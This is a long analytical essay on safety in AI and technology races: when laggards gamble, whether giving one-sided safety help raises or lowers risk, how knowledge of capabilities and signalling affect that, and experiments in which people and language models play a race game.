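A laggard is gambling for resurrection when it rushes out an unsafe system because it expects to lose by playing safe. The risk would be foolish from a better position, but the laggard has little left to lose.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to heads of state in failing wars. A president who will lose office if the war ends badly has little more to lose if it ends worse, and so may keep fighting long after voters would want to stop if they knew how the war was going.

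An invented example shows why a state that is far behind might gamble, even when a disaster would hurt everyone. Suppose the state's loss is 0 if it wins, 0.8 if a rival wins and 1 if there is a disaster. If it plays safe, it has a 5% chance of winning, so its expected loss is 0.76. If it deploys recklessly, it wins 30% of the time and causes a disaster the other 70%, so its expected loss is 0.70. The state therefore gambles, even though a disaster is the more likely result. In an even race, playing safe would win half the time, for an expected loss of 0.40, and the same gamble would leave the state worse off.

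Research on contests reaches a similar conclusion using models that don't include a disaster. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* advises a contestant in a weak position to maximise variability, meaning the spread of its possible results, and one in a strong position to minimise it. Cabral studied firms that choose variance in research races. A later paper by Cabral and Anderson, *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, models two players whose choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not which way it tends to move. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

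Players cannot quit that contest, but *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) lets them drop out at any time. With that option, a follower stays in and relies on the risky move only if it is not too far behind.

### When a laggard gambles and when it gives up

Both kinds of laggard appear in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where two states can deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are neck and neck don't risk being caught cheating. The dangerous runner is slightly behind and can still win, but only by cheating.

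Their Proposition 2 gives conditions under which an unequal race is more dangerous than a tied one. Which race is more dangerous depends on enmity, e, multiplied by p, the chance that the weaker version of the technology either wins the race or causes a disaster when a state deploys it. Otherwise, that version fails harmlessly. A cautious deployment, in which a state uses a version it understands well, has disaster risk r.

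- If e × p is at most 2r, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk in either kind of race.
- If e × p is above 2r but no higher than a threshold τ, the tied race is riskier. The laggard holds back unless it catches up, and then both states deploy cautiously.
- If e × p is above τ, the unequal race is riskier. The laggard deploys a version it barely understands, though after catching up it could field an equally powerful version much more safely.

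The 2r comes from comparing waiting with cautious deployment when knowledge grows very slowly. A tied state that waits has an even chance of losing, so its average loss is e/2. If it keeps deploying cautiously, it eventually either wins or causes a disaster, and the probability of disaster is r/p. Waiting is better as long as e/2 is no more than r/p, or equivalently, ep is no more than 2r.

Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition for races in which cautious deployment is safe enough, full deployment is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. It also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The risks are the same for both states in each race, so the proposition compares different races and does not directly cover help for one side.

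In the paper's illustration, a full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster, a cautious one has a 1% risk, and each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more. The paper maps which kind of race is riskier but does not list the total risks, so the figures below are calculated from its rules. Under those rules, τ is about 0.11.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and p is 14%. Each time the laggard deploys, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If its weapon has any effect, the result is a disaster 79% of the time. The laggard deploys anyway, because its expected loss is 0.84 if it deploys and 0.88 if it waits. Total risk is 41%.

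If p is 12% instead, the laggard's chance of winning per attempt drops to 1%. It expects to lose 0.90 by gambling and 0.88 by waiting, so it holds back. Total risk is then 8%, a fifth of what it was with the slightly more capable laggard. Lower enmity has a similar effect. With p at 14% and enmity at 0.5, the laggard again holds back, and total risk is 7%.

### Catching up, or a safer version of the same weapon

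A third country that saw the 41% race might want to help the laggard. Stafford and colleagues consider this for a future in which animosity between the United States and China has grown and one of them leads in autonomous weapons. Other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general recommendation, since reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deploying may work better.

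Help for a laggard can take at least two forms. One is knowledge that brings it level with the leader, so that it can build the newer weapon and also understands the older one well enough to use it cautiously. For drone swarms, this could be design files and years of trial data from the leader's programme. Another is a safety method that makes the laggard's present weapon less dangerous without helping it catch up, such as a test kit that finds targeting faults in its existing swarm.

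The table compares them in the three races just described. The last two columns come from an unpublished extension of the model, in which the laggard's present weapon becomes safer and nothing else changes.

| Race | Total risk without help | Laggard catches up | Its weapon's disaster risk falls from 11% to 7% | Its weapon's disaster risk falls from 11% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, p = 14% (laggard holds back) | 7% | 7% | 27% | 7% |
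| Enmity 0.9, p = 12% (laggard holds back) | 8% | 8% | 31% | 8% |
| Enmity 0.9, p = 14% (laggard gambles) | 41% | 7% | 27% | 7% |

In the first two races, a moderate safety improvement roughly quadruples total risk. The laggard was holding back because its weapon was too dangerous, and the improvement makes deploying it just worthwhile. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard's expected payoff rises only slightly, from −0.521 to −0.512, while the leader's falls from −0.08 to −0.40. An improvement from 11% to 8% would have changed nothing in this race, because the laggard would still have held back. Total risk returns to roughly where it began only when the weapon is about as safe as the leader's cautious deployment.

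If the laggard already gambles, the same safety method reduces total risk immediately, because the laggard has no restraint left to lose. Risk falls from 41% to 27%, and a large enough improvement lowers it to 7%. Catching up has the same effect on total risk, but it also gives the laggard the leader's more powerful weapon. The leader's expected payoff is −0.51 without help, −0.49 if the laggard catches up and −0.48 if the laggard's weapon becomes as safe as a cautious deployment.

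A leader would therefore gain a little by helping a hostile, capable laggard catch up, but not by helping a less hostile one. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard's catching up lowers the leader's expected payoff from −0.08 to −0.30 and makes the race no safer.

Catching up leaves total risk almost unchanged in the first two races because the leader is already deploying cautiously. In the earlier race with an enmity of 0.3 and faster learning, catching up raises total risk from 3.7% to 8.7%, because the leader waits while it is ahead but both states deploy cautiously if they become tied.

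Knowledge that only partly closes the laggard's gap may be worse still. Suppose, in the race with enmity at 0.9 and p at 12%, the laggard's weapon improves enough to raise its own p to 14%, but its safety doesn't improve. The laggard starts to gamble, and total risk jumps from 8% to 44%. This again extends the model to a change on one side only. Stafford and colleagues have a similar worry about cyber espionage. If states can no longer keep secrets from each other, bitter rivals at the same level of knowledge may become more careful, but some hopeless laggards will become capable enough to gamble.

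So the case for sending a safety method to a laggard is strongest when the laggard has already deployed the weapon or is clearly about to. If the laggard is holding back, a helper would do better to wait until it can offer a very large improvement, or to send nothing. The sudden jumps again arise partly because the model gives each state only a few options.

### Whether people gamble when they fall behind

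*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tests how people behave in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant, and in every round both simultaneously chose either safe or unsafe development.

An unsafe choice moved a company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and also earned it more immediately. If both companies chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

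The winner, but not the losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner that had chosen unsafe half the time in the 60% treatment had a 30% chance of losing its earnings.

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe could expect 6.8. People still chose unsafe 56.4% of the time from the second round on, compared with 55.8% when the maximum was 60% and 64.0% when it was 10%. One figure caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the summary statistics and regressions agree on the direction. The researchers had predicted that people would choose safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. A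 separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

These treatments come close to testing risk compensation when an activity becomes safer for both sides. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 10% would cut the risk of a setback from about 51% to 6.4% for a winner who chose unsafe development at the average rate. If nobody had changed behaviour, the risk would have fallen to 5.6%. By this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, risk compensation cancelled only about 2% of the direct effect.

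That is far less than the quarter to two fifths in the smoother race models, but the comparison is weak. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 43% in the 90% treatment.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In a race of average closeness, if a player had just chosen safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time, that raises the rate to 65%.

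The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thinner. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out what players did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The researchers also looked for these effects only after their main predictions had failed, and one borderline result among several analyses can easily be luck. They list this among the study's limitations.

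The rules also give the player who is ahead more reason to be cautious than the laggard, regardless of how either feels about falling behind. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who gambles and still loses the race faces no penalty for the gamble. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard's failed gamble can be a disaster for both sides.

### Language models in the same race

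In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models played the same two-player game. It compares 60 runs from each of seven models with the choices of 340 human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
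| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

People varied far more than most of the models. When the researchers sorted all the runs by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. GPT-5-nano kept to three patterns in 95% of its runs, and the two Claude models almost always followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano played like people on average, but about half of its runs fitted none of the common patterns.

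The models also reacted to different things. For people, the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice, and that was also true of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash responded to risk much more strongly than people did, choosing unsafe every time at a maximum risk of 10% but 54% of the time at 90%.

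Results on falling behind were mixed. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, the rates were 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. The researchers suspect this reversal arose mainly because a player that has already made many unsafe choices is more likely to be leading, rather than because the model was responding to competitive pressure. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

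Changing such a description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. The results of a simulated race may therefore depend mainly on how the person running it described the players.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in depth only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of them. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. Newer and larger models may do better, but the study does not show this.

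Neither experiment tests the effect of helping a laggard. Both players always face the same rules, so the results cannot show whether a player with cheaper safety would be more careful, or whether its rival would respond by speeding up. Players also start level, and those who fall behind do so partly through their own choices. Because one player's setback does not harm the other, the game also leaves out the main reason to make a rival safer, which is to avoid a shared disaster.

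A closer test would randomly choose one player in each pair to start two steps behind, and both players would lose their earnings if either had a setback. In half the pairs, playing safe would slow the trailing player less, for example by moving them 1.25 steps instead of 1, and their opponent would know this.

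## What each side knows about the other's capability

Most of the results so far assume that both sides can see who is ahead and by how much, but real competitors often can't. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, for example, that the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme from closed cities that most maps left out. A competitor's caution depends partly on where it believes it stands, so a shared safety method may have a different effect on a recipient that has misjudged its position than on one that hasn't.

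### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve their model for three cases. With no information, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With public information, every team knows every capability. In all three cases the teams know that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case, because teams knew what talent and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers can now measure their own systems, so one of the other two cases probably fits better.

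The earlier example of two evenly matched teams that settle at a safety level of 0.625 was a no-information race. In general, two such teams choose a safety level of µ/(2e), or full safety if µ/(2e) is higher than 1.

With private information, a team's safety depends on its own capability, x. Its chance of having the higher capability, and so of winning, is x/µ. If it cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, it loses ε × x/µ from extra disasters in the cases where it would have won anyway. But it also overtakes a rival whose capability is slightly higher than its own. More capable teams are more careful, which bunches the scores together, so the cut raises its chance of winning by more than ε/µ. The increase is ε/((1 − s′)µ), where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. Each extra win is worth s × e. Gain and loss balance when

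s = x/(1 + e),

up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning safely.

With public information, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, as described earlier, and the gap Δ matters instead of either side's own capability.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the total risk in each case:

- No information: 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e.
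- Private information: 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) if µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − µ/(3e) if µ is below e, and e/µ − e²/(3µ²) otherwise.

The table applies these formulas to three races. The choice of races is illustrative.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
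| Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own capability. A team without that knowledge can't discover that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a rival is close behind.

Either of the other two cases can be more dangerous. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ², where µ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. With public information, the danger comes from a small gap between the teams' capabilities, and the chance of a small gap falls only as 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is large. At an enmity of 0.5, the two cases are equally risky when µ is about 1.67.

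Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### Rivals who are close and rivals who are far apart

Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper centres on two opposing effects of public information. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to win when they discover they are close.

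Two hypothetical pairs of states show both effects. Suppose enmity is 0.9, µ is 1.44, and the state with the better score always wins. In the first pair, both states have a capability of 0.72. If each knows only its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.38, and total risk is 62%. If they learn that they are tied, each keeps setting its safety level below the other's until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain.

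In the second pair, one state has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.3. With private information, the stronger state wins with a safety level of 0.63, so total risk is 37%. It takes that risk because it doesn't know whether its rival is just as capable. If both learn that the gap is 0.9, the stronger state can be fully safe and still win, so the risk falls to zero.

With capabilities drawn at random from this range, the gap is at least 0.9 in about 14% of races and less than 0.1 in about 13%. The average risk is 49% whether information is private or public, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these values for their main example. In their working paper's version of the graph, a label marks the two cases as equal when there is no luck.

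A large gap that both sides can see doesn't always calm a race, because a very hostile side that is behind may still gamble. This happens in the 41% race in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### How luck changes the comparison

The comparisons so far leave out luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add it with the contest function described earlier, in which luck matters less as decisiveness, m, rises.

They find that a race with no information is always at least as safe as one with private information. In both cases, any nonzero risk rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when doing so is more likely to change the result. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost entirely by luck.

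They report that, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

They explain the switch by how quickly states become more careful as luck matters more. When two states know they are nearly tied, a small cut in safety can determine who wins a very decisive race, one in which luck matters little. A little more luck makes that cut much less valuable, so both states quickly become more careful. With private information, the expected gap between winner and loser is larger, and a little more luck changes each state's chances less. States therefore become careful more slowly, and laggards that take risks win more often.

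The paper graphs the risks but does not list their values. The table gives values calculated from the paper's formulas, along with a recalculation of the private case.

| Decisiveness, m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, recalculated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 34% | 44% |
| 10 | 12% | 47% | 43% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

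The published formula reproduces the switch near m = 6, but it doesn't seem to solve the game the paper describes. It adds luck to a state's capability, whereas in the contest function luck acts on performance, which is capability minus safety. The two agree only when there is no luck.

At m = 6, the formula gives the most capable state a safety level of 0.84. If its rivals also follow the formula, this state expects a payoff of 0.709. It could get 0.719 by raising its safety to 0.95, so these choices are not an equilibrium.

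The recalculated column comes from finding each state's best response numerically under the paper's stated rules. There, private information is safer than public information at all three levels of luck, so the switch disappears. These values are approximate and unpublished, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues' article passed peer review at the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Someone else should check the discrepancy before anyone relies on either result.

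The paper also contains a smaller error in the same direction. For races without luck, its expression for the level of µ above which public information is more dangerous contains (1 + e)³, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give (1 + e)². At an enmity of 0.5, the error raises the threshold from 1.67 to 2.42.

The two effects of revealing capabilities and the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous don't depend on the disputed formula. Public information can still be safer than private information, for example when luck plays no role, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. But the claim that public information is more dangerous only in highly decisive races is doubtful, at least for the paper's example.

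### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four cases from the Cold War.

In the space race, the gap between the two sides was small and became public. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

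South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, but its rivals did not know how far it had got and did not start a race.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is their example of a large, publicly known gap in capability. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but they could see they were far behind and accepted help with civilian nuclear technology instead.

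During the race to build intercontinental missiles, the United States did not know how few the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles rapidly in response. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

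These examples show that beliefs about a rival's progress affect how hard a state competes. They are weaker evidence about safety, since the missile case covers how many missiles each side built, not how carefully it built them. Argentina and Brazil also had other reasons to stay out of a nuclear race, including the threat of international retaliation. The paper uses the cases to illustrate the model and does not test it against a wider sample.

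### Cheaper safety when capabilities are hidden

None of these papers asks how information changes the effect of cheaper safety. The results below are inferences from extensions of their models.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a method that halves the score both sides lose per unit of safety has the same effect on risk as doubling µ, so the last two rows of the first table show risk before and after both sides receive such a method. At an enmity of 0.5, the method cuts total risk from 56% to 19% with private information, but only from 42% to 23% with public information. Private information is therefore more dangerous than public information before the change, but safer after it. When safety lowers the score less, it is less likely that both sides are weak enough to gamble, but rivals who know their capabilities are close still have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

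When only one side receives the method, its beliefs about the capability gap become important. An example is the earlier race with luck, where m is 10, enmity is 0.5, and help halves the recipient's cost of safety. Here the helper knows the true gap. The recipient chooses its safety based on what it believes the gap to be, and assumes the helper believes the same.

| What the recipient believes | Total risk without help | Total risk with help |
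|---|---|---|
| It is 0.2 behind, which is true | 51% | 40% |
| It is 1 behind, which is true | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| It is 1 behind but is really 0.2 behind, and the helper knows about the mistake | 33% | 37% |
| It is 1 behind but is really 0.2 behind, and the helper doesn't know about the mistake | 47% | 39% |

As described earlier, help lowers total risk when the recipient knows it is close, because the recipient was taking large risks before.

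A recipient that knows it is far behind almost never wins, so the helper can be fully safe and still be very likely to win. Help makes the recipient safer but also raises its chance of winning from 0.2% to about 3%. Total risk rises because the recipient is still less safe than the helper, though it remains tiny.

The recipient that overestimates the helper behaves as if it were far behind. It thinks that it can win only by luck and that losing to a fully safe helper would not be so bad, so it chooses a safety level of 0.60 before the help and a modestly higher 0.71 after. Because the help makes safety less of a handicap, its precautions now take only 0.35 off its score instead of 0.60. In a race that is actually close, this raises its chance of winning from 25% to 50%. The helper sees that it might lose and cuts its own safety from 0.69 to 0.55, which more than cancels the benefit.

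If the helper doesn't know that the recipient has misjudged the gap, it acts as it would in an ordinary close race. It is already taking large risks, so it has less caution left to give up, and help lowers total risk.

In a more decisive race, the recipient's mistake makes help more harmful. At m = 50, if the recipient believes it is 1 behind and the helper knows about the mistake, help raises total risk from 35% to 56%. This 21-point increase is more than twice the 9-point increase found earlier for a recipient that knows the true gap.

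Overestimating the helper can also make a recipient reckless. Suppose the recipient is 1 ahead but thinks the race is tied. With m at 10 again, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and is almost certain to win, so total risk is about 60%. Halving its cost of safety leads it to choose full safety, and the risk almost vanishes. The Manhattan Project was partly similar, in that American officials feared a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

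A helper therefore needs some idea of what the recipient believes as well as how far behind it is. Correcting the recipient's mistaken belief isn't always safer. In the race where the recipient thinks it is 1 behind, telling it the true gap without helping it would raise total risk from 33% to 51%. These calculations hold the recipient's beliefs fixed, though an offer of help might change them.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that the recipient is certain of its mistaken belief. A real government would have a range of estimates and revise them as evidence came in, so the percentages matter less than the fact that the effect of help can change direction.

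### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

A competitor may know its rival's capability but not whether the rival has stopped developing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and each firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped.

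In one version of the model, each firm would prefer to stop immediately if its rival did too, but thinks the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until a disaster occurs.

At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Only much faster detection restores the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss shared safety methods, but their result suggests that if a method also helped each side check whether the other had stopped, a modest improvement in checking could make stopping harder.

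### No model yet combines the two

No published model found so far varies both what the sides know about each other's capabilities and one side's cost of safety, though several recent papers come close. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites Emery-Xu and colleagues on incomplete information about capabilities. Its own version with hidden capabilities gives both firms the same safety threshold.

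*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner with a capability advantage and includes a measure of technological uncertainty, which works like the inverse of decisiveness. But it assigns the same safety level, 0.85, to any player that races, so neither side can achieve safety more easily than the other. Tan sketches an extension in which two states invest different amounts in safety research, so their safety levels can differ, but each state still knows the other's capability. Tan leaves the full development of this extension to a companion paper.

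A combined model would let the helper and recipient hold different beliefs about the gap, give each its own cost of safety, and solve for both sides' choices together. It would also need a correct solution for the case with both private information and luck, since the recalculation above suggests that the published formula can get the comparison with public information backwards.

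## What an offer of safety methods reveals about the side that makes it

A recipient that has misjudged the gap may revise its view whether the helper offers it a safety method or offers nothing. Economists call an action a signal when different types of actor take it at different rates. Anyone who sees the action can then infer which type is more likely.

In an invented example, a recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the helper is far ahead and a 50% chance that the race is close. It expects a helper that is far ahead to offer its safety methods 80% of the time, and a helper in a close race to do so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a helper is far ahead, given that it made an offer, is

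(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An offer therefore raises the recipient's belief from 50% to 80%. If the helper offers nothing, the belief falls to 20%, so silence is informative too. It can even be more informative than an offer. If the two rates were 95% and 60%, an offer would raise the belief to only 61%, while silence would lower it to 11%.

A side that is far ahead may be more likely to offer safety methods, because a large enough lead lets it help its rival without reducing its own safety, as in the earlier extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

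### Give up, gamble or speed up

What the recipient does with its new belief depends on what it would gain by cutting corners. Suppose that cutting corners adds D to the chance of a disaster and takes F off the chance that the helper wins safely. A recipient with enmity e then prefers to cut corners when

e × F > D.

The belief matters because F may depend on the gap. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and D is 20 percentage points. The recipient then cuts corners if it expects F to be more than 33 points. The table continues the invented example but leaves out, for now, any effect of the method itself. In the middle column, F is 40 points in a close race and 25 if the helper is far ahead. The last column swaps the two figures.

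| What the recipient sees | Cutting corners works best in a close race | Cutting corners works best from far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (20% belief that the helper is far ahead) | F = 37, cuts corners | F = 28, stays careful |
| No signal (50%) | F = 32.5, stays careful | F = 32.5, stays careful |
| An offer (80%) | F = 28, stays careful | F = 37, cuts corners |

In the middle column, a recipient that gets an offer concludes that it has little chance of winning, so it stops competing hard. If no offer comes, it speeds up because it thinks the race is close. In the last column, a recipient that gets an offer gambles, like the laggards in Stafford and colleagues' model that could still win by taking a large risk.

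An offer from the side that seemed to be behind can also make the race look closer. A navy that offers its rival a good way to test drone swarms for targeting faults has probably built a swarm advanced enough to be worth testing.

In both columns the recipient would have been careful without a signal, so signalling raises its system's average risk from zero to 10%. But at an enmity of 0.63, the recipient in the middle column cuts corners unless it receives an offer. The same signal then lowers the average risk from 20% to 10%.

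The method itself may undo the effect of the news. If the recipient accepts it and D falls from 20 points to 10, cutting corners is worthwhile whenever F is above about 17. The recipient in the middle column then cuts corners, even though it has just learned from the offer that it is probably far behind.

The 80% and 20% rates may not last either, because a helper in a close race would also want the recipient to be careful. Suppose that, in the middle column, cutting corners raises the recipient's chance of winning from 45% to 65% in a close race, and from 5% to 10% if the helper is far ahead. A helper with the same enmity gains 0.32 from a careful recipient in a close race and 0.23 when far ahead. If neither helper lost anything by sharing, both would make the offer and it would reveal nothing. An offer clearly separates them only if the loss from sharing is less than 0.23 for the far-ahead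 helper and more than 0.32 for the helper in a close race.

### Revealing knowledge to prove strength

Economists have studied signals of this kind in research races for more than forty years. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models a firm that wants to show investors how good its research is, but every way of doing so also gives competitors useful knowledge. The firm can raise money more cheaply by publishing part of what it knows, but this makes its competitors more likely to succeed, as Anton and Yao (2002) explain in *The Sale of Ideas*.

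*The Sale of Ideas* applies the same principle to an inventor who has no patent. The inventor reveals part of an idea to two possible buyers, who infer how much more there is and bid for the rest. To be believed, the inventor must also put up money and lose it if the idea earns nothing. An inventor who can put up less money has to reveal more of the idea.

*Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao, 2003) models an innovator that has found a cheaper way to make a new product and decides how much of the method to describe in a patent application. If a court strikes the patent down, a rival can use whatever the innovator described. The rival also infers from the description how low the innovator's costs are, and it produces less when it believes it faces a stronger competitor.

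Suppose that the product's price is 100 minus total output, that anyone can make it for 40 a unit, and that the innovator can make it for 20. (The numbers are invented, but the results follow from the paper's equations.) In equilibrium, the innovator discloses a way to make it for 30, and the rival correctly infers that the innovator can make it for 20. If the patent is invalidated, the rival makes 20 units, as many as if the innovator had discovered nothing. The disclosed method leads the rival to make more, but knowing that the innovator has a still lower cost leads it to make less, and here the two effects cancel. If the rival had learned the innovator's cost but none of its method, it would have made about 13 units. If it had learned the full method, it would have made about 27.

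Innovators in this model therefore withhold much of what they know, and any that reveal everything are the less capable ones. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, similarly find that when patents give weak protection, firms fully disclose small inventions and rely mainly on secrecy for large ones. A complete disclosure may therefore be a sign that the discloser had little to lose by sharing.

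### Publishing to make a rival quit

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) studies a leader that publishes early results to persuade a follower to drop out. Each firm's first stage of research yields a result between 0 and 1, and better results tend to lead to more valuable products. Publishing costs a little, so a leader that had abandoned the project would not do it, and a published result therefore shows that the leader is continuing. But a follower with a worse result can use the publication to close part of the gap.

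In another invented example, suppose that developing a product costs 0.6 and that competition reduces its value by a fifth. By Gill's formulas, a follower needs a result of at least 0.5 to continue if it is sure the leader will continue, but only 0.2 if the leader has quit. Suppose also that the follower's result is 0.3 and that publication closes half the gap between its result and the leader's. If the leader publishes a result of 0.6, the follower improves to 0.45 and quits, but if the leader publishes 0.8, the follower improves to 0.55 and stays in. For this reason, leaders in Gill's model often publish good results and keep very good ones secret.

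A leader can also deter its rival by staying silent. When competition is strong and development costs are moderate, the follower in Gill's model assumes that a silent leader is continuing, so the leader gains nothing by publishing and keeps its results to itself.

An announcement may also encourage a rival by showing that a problem can be solved. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that can announce that it has applied for a patent without giving technical details. If the two firms' research projects are not very similar, the announcement can deter the follower from investing in research. If they are very similar, the leader's success makes the follower more optimistic about its own project, so it invests.

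The researchers checked this against press releases from American firms. They found more announcements where firms' research was less alike and where firms tend to back off from a strong competitor. Glaeser and Landsman (2019), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, also found that patent applicants in more competitive industries chose to publish earlier. Both results fit the idea that firms publish to deter rivals, but neither shows that the rivals then gave up.

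The law-review article *Publish or Perish* argues that a firm about to lose a patent race may do better to publish its findings to keep anyone else from winning. This motive has no obvious counterpart in safety research, because publishing a safety method does not stop the leader from building its system.

### What changes when the knowledge concerns safety

All these models correspond to one-sided help, because knowledge passes from a side that has it to a side that lacks it. Some of their assumptions fit safety methods better than others.

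In the Anton and Yao models, firms can hide knowledge but cannot reveal knowledge they don't have. This assumption fits well when a helper shares a test that the recipient can try on its own systems, but poorly when the helper claims that its own systems passed.

The models also assume that the disclosed knowledge is the same kind that makes the innovator strong. A firm that publishes a cheap production method must have low costs, but a developer that publishes a good safety test might still be slow at building powerful systems. A test that finds faults only in very capable systems is stronger evidence that its developer can build them, since the developer probably needed such a system to create the test.

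A helper that makes its rival safer also reduces its own risk of suffering a shared disaster, whereas a manufacturer that lowers a competitor's costs loses sales without a similar benefit. This makes offering help more attractive, perhaps enough that helpers in a close race do it too. An offer of safety methods is then a weaker signal of strength than an offer of equally useful production know-how.

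The biggest difference may be in how the rival reacts. The 2003 model depends on a rival that becomes more timid when it sees strength. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by contrast, each lab in a nearly even two-lab race speeds up when the other does. A helper that appeared to be moving fast would lead such a rival to speed up, so the helper would have a reason to hide its strength.

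### When an offer reveals little

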